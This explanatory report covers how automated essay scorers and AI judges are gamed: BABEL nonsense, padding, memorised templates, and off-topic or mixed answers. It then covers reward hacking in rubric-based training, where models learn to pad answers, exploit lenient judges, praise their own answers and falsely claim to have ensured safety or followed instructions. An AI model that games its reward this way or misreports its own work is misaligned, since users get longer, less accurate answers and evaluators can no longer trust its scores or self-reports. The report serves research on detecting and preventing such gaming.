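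Some programs accepted answers with even less content. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, tested short-answer scorers with irrelevant text and found that even a meaningless string of letters could pass as correct. An essay scorer that checked spelling would have penalised that. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tested later scorers for medical education, which used neural networks, and still found three main types of trick that could get wrong answers accepted. Training the scorers on examples of these tricks made them significantly less susceptible.

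### The case for the scoring programs

Supporters of automated scoring can reply that a test should be judged on the people who take it, and few of them submit gibberish. If a program predicts human scores for those people accurately, consistently and cheaply, its mistakes on artificial essays may matter little. Human raters also make mistakes, so a program doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

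This defence is stronger if the scores also predict something other than human scores on the same essay. An ETS study in Wendler and Bridgeman collected other evidence of writing ability from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. The test scores correlated with it as follows:

| Other evidence | One human rater | e-rater | One human rater and e-rater | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
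| Trained raters' scores for the student's coursework | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| The student's comparison of their own writing with their peers' | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

E-rater's scores were related to how well people wrote elsewhere, though less closely than a human rater's were. One human rater plus e-rater predicted course grades almost as well as two human raters, but adding e-rater was less helpful for the other two measures. In a later evaluation of more than 750,000 GRE essays, scores from a newer version of e-rater generally correlated better than human scores with results on other parts of the GRE, undergraduate grades and whether English was the student's best language.

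Attali and Burstein tested consistency by comparing the scores of almost 2,000 pupils who had each written two essays. The correlation between a pupil's two scores was 0.59 with e-rater and 0.58 with the average of two human raters. However, a pupil who habitually writes long essays will get similar scores on both from any program that rewards length.

The defence also assumes that real candidates don't tailor their essays to the program, and some GRE results cast doubt on this. On the opinion essays, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China about 0.6 standard deviations higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages of well-written text. A human rater may notice that such a passage doesn't quite fit the question, while e-rater gives full credit for its grammar and structure. Candidates from Taiwan, who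 speak the same language, did not show this difference, which fits the coaching explanation better than one based on language alone.

But coaching may not be the only cause. Another ETS study of differences between groups found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors and tended to overvalue long essays. Not all groups benefited. On the critiques, e-rater scored African American candidates up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did. The researchers therefore recommended against averaging e-rater's scores with human ones in the GRE. They proposed using e-rater only as a check, with a second person reading the essay whenever the program's score differed from the first reader's by more than half a point.

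## Detecting gamed essays, and what detection leaves unsolved

Testing companies have mostly responded to known tricks by adding filters to their scoring programs. ETS calls e-rater's filters "advisories". According to Perelman, they flag essays that repeat themselves too much, stray from the topic, restate the question, are too short or too long, or have a structure the program can't parse. A flag means e-rater's score is probably unreliable, and in high-stakes tests ETS usually sends the essay to a human reader.

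These filters catch only what their designers thought to look for. When ETS researchers generated more than 100,000 essays with BABEL, the nonsense generator, e-rater's 2014 filters flagged none of them.

### The BABEL detector

Cahill and colleagues then built a filter for BABEL essays. They chose 100 essay questions from five writing tasks: two from a graduate admissions test, one from a test for trainee teachers and two from an English test. For each question, they generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays. They compared these with about 97,000 essays candidates wrote in real tests, chosen so that both groups had similar e-rater scores. The filter therefore couldn't succeed just by separating high scores from low ones.

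The detector used the same features as e-rater. The researchers trained it on 80% of the essays and tested it on the rest, and it classified all 41,260 test essays correctly.

The features that give a nonsense essay a high score can also help detect it. The earlier three-feature scorer adds 1.2 points for the nonsense essay's long words, but real essays almost never have words that long, so a detector can use the same feature to flag the essay. In the ETS data, vocabulary rarity alone separated BABEL essays from real ones almost perfectly on all five tasks.

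The researchers also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests to see whether it would flag honest candidates. It flagged 90, or about one in 4,800, according to the paper's table. The paper's summary gives the total as 76, but the table shows that figure for one English task alone. Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable and given 31 the lowest score of 1 and the last one a 2, so the detector posed little risk to competent writers. One flagged essay mentions "the perusing sectiom", apparently meaning the reading section, so its writer may have been swapping ordinary words for synonyms.

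All the nonsense in the study came from one generator, so the perfect result shows only that the detector recognises BABEL. To find a more general method, Cahill and colleagues measured how closely the words in an essay are related. Software can represent each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. The measure is

cohesion = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of content words

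where vᵢ and vⱼ are the lists for two words, and the cosine is higher when the lists are more alike. On the English test's opinion task, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and real ones 0.132. With the best cut-off, the share of BABEL essays caught would exceed the share of real essays wrongly flagged by 98 percentage points. On the other English task, which asks candidates to compare two sources, the difference would be only 60 points. A cut-off that caught 80% of the nonsense there would also flag 20% of the real essays.

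### Perelman's reply

By the time of the study, ETS had also updated e-rater itself, adding measures of coherence and grammar. The 2014 version gave most of the BABEL essays a 4 or 5 out of 6. The 2016 version gave many more 3s on some tasks, but its scores hardly changed on the trainee teachers' test and didn't change at all on the task with two sources. Based on the published charts, Perelman says almost all the nonsense essays on that task still got a 5.

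He called the detector "a solution in search of a problem", because no candidate can run BABEL in an examination. He expected e-rater to keep rewarding padding and memorised rare words. He said test-preparation companies already teach both to candidates who can afford the classes.

Cahill and colleagues had acknowledged that students were unlikely to write anything so incoherent, and that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to catch. Their results support Perelman on this point. Human raters had already given 89 of the 90 flagged essays the lowest score or none, so the detector would have changed few results in a test with human readers. The detector is more useful where a program scores alone, as on the practice website that Perelman used. The researchers suggest that such sites give flagged essays a zero.

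The evidence that memorised words raise scores is weaker. In the ETS experiment, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones left the score unchanged for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman has better evidence that padding raises scores, since the longest BABEL essays got the highest ones.

Perelman's broader objection is that catching fake essays doesn't improve the scores of real ones. Suppose two candidates write essays of the same length, with equally good grammar and vocabulary, but one argues well and the other contradicts herself. No filter should flag either essay, since both candidates are writing honestly. If the program can't evaluate an argument, it will give them similar scores. This is construct underrepresentation, and a better detector can't fix it. But BABEL's high scores don't show how often real candidates get the wrong score, so they don't by themselves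 justify his demand that ETS immediately stop using e-rater in these tests.

### Memorised templates

Perelman recalls an older example of coaching from Brooklyn College, where readers in one testing period found a whole batch of papers that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Candidates for English tests now go further and memorise templates, which are essays with gaps for the topic. The fixed text might say that the topic is widely debated and has both benefits and drawbacks, which would suit an essay on school uniforms or space travel.

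Templates are a particular problem for the Pearson Test of English (PTE), which people take to qualify for universities, jobs or residency. Candidates can find templates on websites and social media. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's detector for the essay task. The detector compares short stretches of the essay with known templates and with the question, allowing for small changes in wording. It then counts the words that match neither, which are probably the candidate's own. A model trained on human labels uses these counts to flag essays that rely heavily on a template.

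In a test on 106 essays, the detector caught 32 (58%) of the 55 that people had labelled as heavily templated. It flagged none of the other 51, but with so few essays, the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 6%.

People also disagree about what counts as a template. In a separate exercise with 4,000 responses, two readers gave the same yes-or-no label to 77%, with a kappa of 0.45. Readers often give a candidate the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognise it only after seeing the same sentences in several essays.

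Since 2022, Pearson's system has automatically given a zero to responses it flags as gamed, so a mistaken flag can give an honest response a zero. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) reports a check on 2,000 essays. Two human raters agreed on 1,530 of them, and the system flagged 16 of these that neither rater had flagged. Pearson reviewed the 16 and judged every flag correct. But the reviewers knew the system had flagged these essays, and the comparison leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, where mistakes are most likely.

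Samant and colleagues found that each new version of the detector caught more templates at first, then fewer as word spread that the "algorithm had changed" and candidates switched to new ones. Pearson now searches the web and its own test responses for new templates.

But according to Samant and colleagues, online videos increasingly warn candidates that a template alone won't earn a high score and that they must write about the topic in correct English. If candidates follow this advice, the detector encourages the skill the test is meant to measure, though the study gives no figures on whether they do.

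### Adding human readers

In 2024 Pearson added human raters to score the content of two speaking tasks alongside the automated system. The raters see whether the detector found significant, some or little evidence of gaming. If a rater and the system disagree about the content score, a senior rater decides. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* says that human and AI scoring of content now covers seven of the test's 22 question types. The essay is one of them, according to *Major Changes in PTE from August 2025 What You Need to Know*, a guide from the test-preparation company PTE Panacea.

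Having a human rater judge the content of every response goes further than sending only flagged essays to a person, because an answer that misses the point can lose marks even if the detector doesn't flag it. The detector also helps raters recognise templates they haven't seen before.

The detector's verdict could also influence a rater too much, just as a previous score can influence an AI judge. In a field test with 998 people, speaking scores with and without the human raters correlated at 0.95. But the raters didn't see the detector's verdicts, so the test doesn't show how the verdicts affect scoring.

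### Short answers and language models

Language models can often process the meaning of a sentence, so they should be harder to fool than a program that counts long words. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues compared a language model with ACTA, an older kind of scorer, on questions from a medical exam, such as naming a patient's most likely diagnosis. ACTA gives each new answer the same mark as the most similar answer that people have already marked. It is almost as accurate as human markers on real answers.

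The researchers tested three kinds of gamed answer. One copied words from the question, another summarised the patient's case without giving a diagnosis, and a third combined a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, which the examination's rules count as incorrect. They then trained ACTA on labelled examples of all three tricks, or on two of them before testing it on the third. They also gave GPT-4 the questions and answers and asked it to mark 100 gamed answers of each kind. The shares of gamed answers that the scorers accepted were:

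| Gamed answer | ACTA, no extra training | ACTA, trained on all three tricks | ACTA, trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Right and wrong diagnoses together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

The extra training helped ACTA against two of the tricks even when it included no examples of them, but it helped against copied words only when it included examples.

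GPT-4 rejected almost all the mixed answers without needing examples, but it accepted more of the copied words than ACTA did. Its explanations suggest that it sometimes worked out a diagnosis from the question and credited the candidate with it, even though the copied words gave none. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may make this mistake less often. GPT-4 also marked 7% of a sample of real answers incorrectly.

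An official answer gives the judge something definite to check. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two models answer difficult questions normally, then again while padding the answer, listing several possibilities when unsure, or giving the correct answer and later contradicting it. Four small models judged whether the answers matched the official ones. In nearly every comparison, these tactics lowered the average score.

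Khatore and colleagues also compared right-or-wrong marking with partial credit on a set of hard science questions. Under right-or-wrong marking, listing several possibilities turned a failing answer into a passing one in at most 9% of cases. When the judges could give partial credit, the tactic raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases. The partial-credit figures count even a tiny increase as a success, so they exaggerate the difference. The smallest judge, Gemma 2 2B, was unreliable even without any tricks, and accepted every answer on some sets of questions. The study also used the same tactics for every question, whereas PTE candidates changed theirs when the old ones stopped working.

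### Repetition and nonsense in essays

An essay has no official answer, so the judge has less to check it against. Here the results depend heavily on how developers use the language model. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained a small language model called DeBERTa on about 15,500 pupils' essays to predict human scores. Unlike most AI judges, it doesn't read a rubric or follow instructions. Its scores agreed with human ones at a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.87, which is very high. The ETS researchers then altered the test essays, with these results on a six-point scale:

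| Change to the essay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Words shuffled | −2.10 |
| Paragraphs shuffled | −0.06 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Impressive but meaningless paragraph added | −0.05 |
| Whole essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Whole essay repeated twice | +1.28 |

Fancy words didn't raise the model's scores, but repetition worked as well as it had on e-rater more than 20 years earlier. Nearly 80% of the essays gained at least a point when their text was repeated once. A simple filter could catch repetition, but no filter would fix the other problem, which is that shuffling the paragraphs made almost no difference to the score. A pupil who organises an essay well may therefore get little credit for it.

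Walsh and Ivan (2026) found the opposite for repetition in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* They tested a system that uses GPT-5 models to look for specific qualities in an answer, such as ways of resolving a conflict, and combines the findings into a score from 1 to 5. The 545 answers came from a test of personal and professional skills and averaged only 54 words. Repeating an answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, while restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

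The instructions may explain the difference. DeBERTa learned from essays in which length and quality usually went together, while the GPT-5 models were instructed to score qualities that repetition doesn't add. But the two studies also used very different kinds of writing. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Llama models without special training tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did. Padding may therefore raise scores less with these models, but they may also give too high a score to a pupil who has barely developed an idea.

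Nonsense seems to do less well with ChatGPT than it did with e-rater, though the evidence is thin. Curmudgucation's *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, a blog post by a former English teacher, describes giving paragraphs generated by BABEL to the free version of ChatGPT. The chatbot praised the "strong philosophical ambition" of one but also said its meaning was unclear, and it later called another passage "semantically unstable". The author didn't ask for a score and complains that ChatGPT never called the text nonsense, but it did notice a problem that e-rater had missed.

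In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), AI judges scored other models' answers to questions that often made no sense. The organisers had shuffled the words in some questions, replaced them with random text or swapped in questions about other material. The average score from the basic judge fell only from 65 to 49 out of 100. Some answers may have deserved credit, because the models had noticed that they couldn't answer the question.

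### Off-topic and memorised answers

Walsh and Ivan also tested a stock phrase by adding the same sentence to every answer, a promise to approach the situation respectfully and without judgement. This raised the average score by 0.17 points. The scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained the most. A candidate could memorise several such sentences, but the study tested only one.

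Walsh and Ivan tested off-topic answers by pairing each question with a real answer to a different one. When the two questions tested different skills, the average score fell to 1.69, and 35% of the answers got the minimum score of 1. When both questions tested the same skill, such as collaboration, the average was 2.38 and only 13% got the minimum. The same-skill answers kept about two-thirds of the points above the minimum that they had earned on their own questions.

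This resembles a candidate reciting a prepared answer about teamwork. A good candidate usually loses marks this way, but a weak one might still gain by memorising someone else's excellent answer. The experiment didn't test that possibility directly, because it moved answers of every quality to new questions. Walsh and Ivan recommend flagging unusual responses even when the scorer usually penalises them, so that the people who use the scores know what the candidate wrote.

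## What happens when AI models are trained to satisfy a rubric

A test candidate who memorises stock phrases gets only a few attempts and usually has to guess which phrases earned the marks. A model in rubric-based reinforcement learning gets far more attempts. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model answered each of 12,519 questions 16 times on each of five passes, so the judge scored about a million answers.

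Training a model to satisfy a rubric resembles repeated test preparation by a pupil who sees only the marks, never the rubric, and keeps whatever habits preceded good marks. The pupil may know that some of these habits are tricks, but a model can learn them without intending to cheat. If answers that end with a warning to see a doctor score higher, the training algorithm makes such endings more common. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises without the improvement the score is supposed to measure.

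The algorithm in most of these experiments, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same question:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Over a million answers, a judge's random errors largely cancel out, as they do when scores are averaged, but a consistent error keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

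### How a padded answer wins

Suppose a rubric for the question about removing a tick has ten criteria, each worth one point. Nine are presence criteria, such as mentioning tweezers, cleaning the bite and watching for a rash, and the tenth requires every claim to be correct. A padded answer meets all nine presence criteria but adds four false claims, such as an invented infection rate, so it loses the point for correctness and scores 9. A short answer that meets five of the presence criteria and contains nothing false scores 6.

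The padded answer scores higher even though the judge has made no mistake. Accuracy adds only 1 to the score, so an answer that made all nine points without a false claim would score 10. Adding the four missing points to the short answer raises its score by 4 and lowers it by at most 1, however many of the added details are wrong.

Suppose the model writes four answers to this question. One is padded and scores 9, two are short and correct and score 6 each, and a weaker one scores 5. The average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the padded answer has an advantage of +1.67 and the short correct ones have −0.33. The algorithm therefore makes the two correct answers less likely only because they are shorter.

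### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In the padded example, the judge applies the rubric correctly. Real judges also make mistakes, and Mahmoud and colleagues tried to measure the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's small open-weight model, on medical questions and on science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on the training.

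On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of both, but it costs much more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak judges.

The researchers tested a saved copy of the model on 300 questions after every 25 training steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited in the new answers but had not credited in the previous copy's answers, and calculated

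exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the second, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The results were:

| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
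| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical training with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the model's apparent new achievements were ones that no panel member recognised. This share rose similarly in versions of the model with twice and more than four times as many parameters.

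Chance could also explain a rising rate. Even a model that has stopped learning will gain some credits because its answers and the judge's verdicts vary, and as real improvement slows, those credits make up a larger share of the new ones. The researchers also tested the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, where chance credits from the training judge can't affect the score. Both medical models started at 21.4 out of 100. The one trained with the strong judge reached 31.6, while the one trained with the weak judge reached 29.3 at step 200 and then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the model at first and then undid about a fifth of the gain.

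Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They tested it on a harder set of HealthBench questions and scored its answers with the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the maximum length.

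The gap between weak and strong judges would be easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy check. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on answers from older models that had not been trained against these judges. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 for medicine and 74.5 for science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 on both. Yet in training, the weaker judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one. As with e-rater, agreement on ordinary answers did little to predict how the scorer would perform once answers had adapted to it.

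GPT-OSS-120B also agreed with the experts about as closely as the individual panel members did. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been correct, so the panel's figure of 15% to 28% is only a rough estimate of how often the strong judge was wrong.

### Ability or knowing what the examiner wants

Checking every answer with three expensive models is impractical for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a sign of trouble that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

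gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the criteria, the kind of answer it would write if it could see them. In all four training runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. When the model was trained with the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising.

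This test also showed that much of the score depends on access to the criteria. When the untrained model could see the medical rubrics, the panel gave its answers 0.75 out of 1. Without the rubrics, its answers scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised that above 0.38. So the model could already make most of the points that the rubrics listed. It mainly lacked information about which points the rubric writer had in mind, and a model without that information can improve its chances by mentioning more points.

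### Three kinds of judge error

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups, which the tick question can illustrate:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | Tells the user to clean the bite and wash their hands | Only the advice about the bite |
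| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | Explains why the user shouldn't squeeze the tick | "Grip it gently", with no reason |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | Tells the user to see a doctor if a fever follows | A remark that ticks can carry disease |

Within the first group, the usual error was to accept an answer that met only one of two required conditions. This made up 32.9% of all cases, although the judge's instructions required an answer to meet every part of a criterion.

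Human markers can be generous in the same way, as with "so more water can leave" in the answer about drying clothes, but they may be recognising what the pupil meant. The same generosity is riskier in training. Vague answers are easier to write than precise ones, so the algorithm will favour them whenever they score as well.

The weak and strong judges made the three errors in nearly the same proportions, and these hardly changed during training. The model seems to have found more opportunities to exploit the same kinds of error rather than new kinds of trick. However, this evidence relies on language models to describe other models' mistakes, and a different set of categories might have shown changes.

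The errors in Yang and colleagues' experiments were also almost all in the model's favour. Cases where the training judge rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted never exceeded 3.1%. Training helps to produce this imbalance. When the judge wrongly credits a bad feature, the algorithm makes that feature more common, so the error has more chances to recur, whereas a good feature that is wrongly rejected becomes less common and gives the judge fewer chances to repeat the mistake.

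### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A better judge reduces these errors, but it doesn't solve the problem in the padded example. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three models on the judging panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

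Without the rubrics, the panel's average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse in every other respect. They were also nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. The overall decline was much smaller in science, at 0.31 points, so how much the answers worsen depends on the subject or its rubrics.

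The judges without rubrics still had some guidance: instructions that named the first five qualities in the table and required them to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it comes close to describing the two models being compared. No doctors or patients compared the answers.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same original model and rubric collection but a different training judge. With the standard rubric reward, the trained model beat the original on only 3.1% of the medical questions, and its answers averaged 9,195 characters. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

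Their results also show how much such comparisons depend on the judge's instructions. Another of their models, trained with a modified reward, wrote answers averaging 6,748 characters, compared with 2,432 for the original. It won 20.7% of the comparisons under the instructions Mahmoud and colleagues had used, and 88.6% under another set. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how the model with the standard reward did under the second set. The exact figure of 78.4% therefore deserves little weight. The lower ratings for factual correctness are more worrying, because they are harder to explain by a preference for short answers.

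### Why the rubrics favour adding more

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, while the rest fitted neither group. HealthBench's doctors wrote a more balanced set, with 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer about ticks should contain, but not every false or useless thing a chatbot might add.

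The trained model improved mostly on what was easy to add:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
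| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The trained model improved most on disclaimers, where one sentence about seeing a doctor can earn credit on hundreds of questions. It improved much less on specific facts, which vary from question to question. Despite the better disclaimers, the judges without rubrics rated it slightly lower for safety than the original model.

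The researchers also followed the same questions through training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the longer answers apparently contained more errors simply because they made more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these correlations don't establish that the imbalance caused the decline. They suggest experiments that change the rubrics' weights or add criteria that penalize particular faults. Later studies have run some experiments of this kind.

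Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained the model Qwen3-4B several times and changed only the reward. One version rewarded the model solely for covering a list of key points, and another solely for containing no unsupported claims:

| Training reward | Claims per answer | Answers with every claim supported | Coverage of key points (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 21.4% | 0.46 |
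| Coverage only | 36.0 | 9.7% | 0.55 |
| Support only | 11.7 | 41.2% | 0.33 |

Nothing else differed, so the reward must have caused the longer answers and the loss of accuracy. The second half of the experiment shows the risk of the opposite mistake, because a model can also avoid errors by saying less.

More claims could account for the whole loss of accuracy here too. If each claim were right or wrong independently, all 16 claims being supported 21.4% of the time would imply that each is 90.8% reliable, and all 36 being supported 9.7% of the time would imply that each is 93.7% reliable. This is only a rough check because the claims are not independent, but it fits the correlations that Mahmoud and colleagues found. One more false claim can matter to someone removing a tick, even if the average claim is as reliable as before.

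Training only on coverage also had benefits. The model did better than the original on a separate benchmark scored with checklists, and its win rate against a fixed competitor in creative writing rose from 20.8% to 37.6%. AI judges produced these results too, so some of the improvement in writing may come from the judges favoring longer answers.

Ryu and colleagues tested the suspected cause more directly by raising the weights of the absence criteria. The trained model still beat the original on only 8.5% of the medical questions. When they instead made the reward account for unnecessary and false sentences, the trained model won on 68.0%. This confirms that the reward caused the decline, but the share of weight on absence criteria may be only part of the explanation, because raising it doesn't penalize faults that the rubric doesn't list.

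### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't see how much of a rise in score comes from better answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that made this visible by planting a known bias in the judge. The researchers treat the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, much like an essay score. They define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true quality stays level or falls. They used two judges. One scored each answer against its rubric as usual, from 0 to 1, and the other added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The model trained on the total, but the researchers could track the two parts separately.

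They trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and on tasks that required following detailed instructions, with four planted preferences in each. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Planted preference | Task | Training step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, friendly endings | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Endings with phrases like "feel free" | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
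| Words related to "empower" | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| A three-part structure | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Praise for its own answer | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Praise for its own answer | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones, and below 1 if it was less common. The features with the lowest ratios took longest to become common. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on good answers also reinforces any habit that appears in them, which gives the algorithm an early start. Six runs is a small sample, and a feature's initial frequency could matter as much as its odds ratio, because the judge can't reward something the model never writes. The researchers suspect that rarity prevented hacking in the other two runs.

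Hacking usually spread quickly once it began. The exception was the three-part structure, which was hard for the model to produce. When the researchers simply asked for that structure, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The effect on the models' abilities varied. On a separate test of instruction following, training without a planted bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three models that learned a shortcut scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The model that learned to write "feel free" improved to 44.4, but the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

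A bonus of half the scale is large, and real biases may be smaller, though a bonus of 0.3 still produced hacking in the two settings where the researchers tried it. The "true quality" score also came from an AI judge, but the researchers scored a sample by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average. The experiment is good evidence of how a model picks up a bias, but not of how often real judges have one strong enough to matter.

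Self-praise also appears when no one has deliberately added it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how many of 541 answers to an instruction-following test ended with a summary or self-assessment. The original model ended 10 answers this way, and one of them explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. After training with one rubric-based reward, the model ended 133 answers this way, and 56 made the claim. It also failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters, apparently because of text it had added around its answers. A model trained with another rubric-based reward ended only 17 answers this way, so the habit depends on what the judge rewards.

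### Comparison with keyword-stuffed essays

A student who answers the question about drying clothes with "evaporation, damp air, wind" relies on a scorer that gives credit for mentioning relevant terms. The trained models benefited from the same weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists it among the ways models exploit a rubric's wording, and gives the example of a model stating "I have ensured safety" without doing so. The closest parallel to keyword stuffing is the model that learned to use words related to "empower", because those words earned a bonus whether or not the answer was good. In both cases, the score hardly falls when the rest of the text is false or useless.

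But an AI judge reads for meaning, at least to some extent, so a list of keywords would usually fail a criterion that requires an explanation, and a BABEL essay would meet few criteria at all. The trained models got their scores with fluent text that was mostly on topic, and even judges without rubrics rated their answers as more complete. Unlike with a keyword list, some of the improvement was real.

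The comparison with essay scoring also depends on the judge. A weak judge that credits a remark about disease as advice to see a doctor makes much the same mistake as a program that counts keywords. A strong judge gives credit that is mostly deserved, and the problem is what the rubric leaves out. That is closer to Linda Mabry's complaint about pupils who write to the rubric and produce essays that meet every criterion but lack substance.

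Fluent padding is harder to detect than stuffed keywords. ETS could recognise BABEL essays by their strange vocabulary, but a padded medical answer uses the same words as a thorough one. To tell them apart, a grader has to check whether the claims are true and whether the reader needed them.

A model trained to satisfy a rubric may keep padding its answers when nobody is scoring them, whereas a student who pads an exam essay can still write a short email the next day. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model without using HealthBench's questions or criteria, but its answers to those questions still grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

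It is less clear whether this affects the chatbots most people use. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their developers deliberately kept training after quality had started to fall. Shan and Shao report that companies have used rubric-like criteria to train much larger models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, but have only partly documented how.

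## Scoring rules that penalise padding and false claims

A candidate who is unsure of an answer can write down everything that comes to mind and hope the examiner credits the right part. Models in rubric-based training have a similar incentive, because an extra claim can earn credit while a false one carries little penalty. British exam boards have rules that remove much of this incentive.

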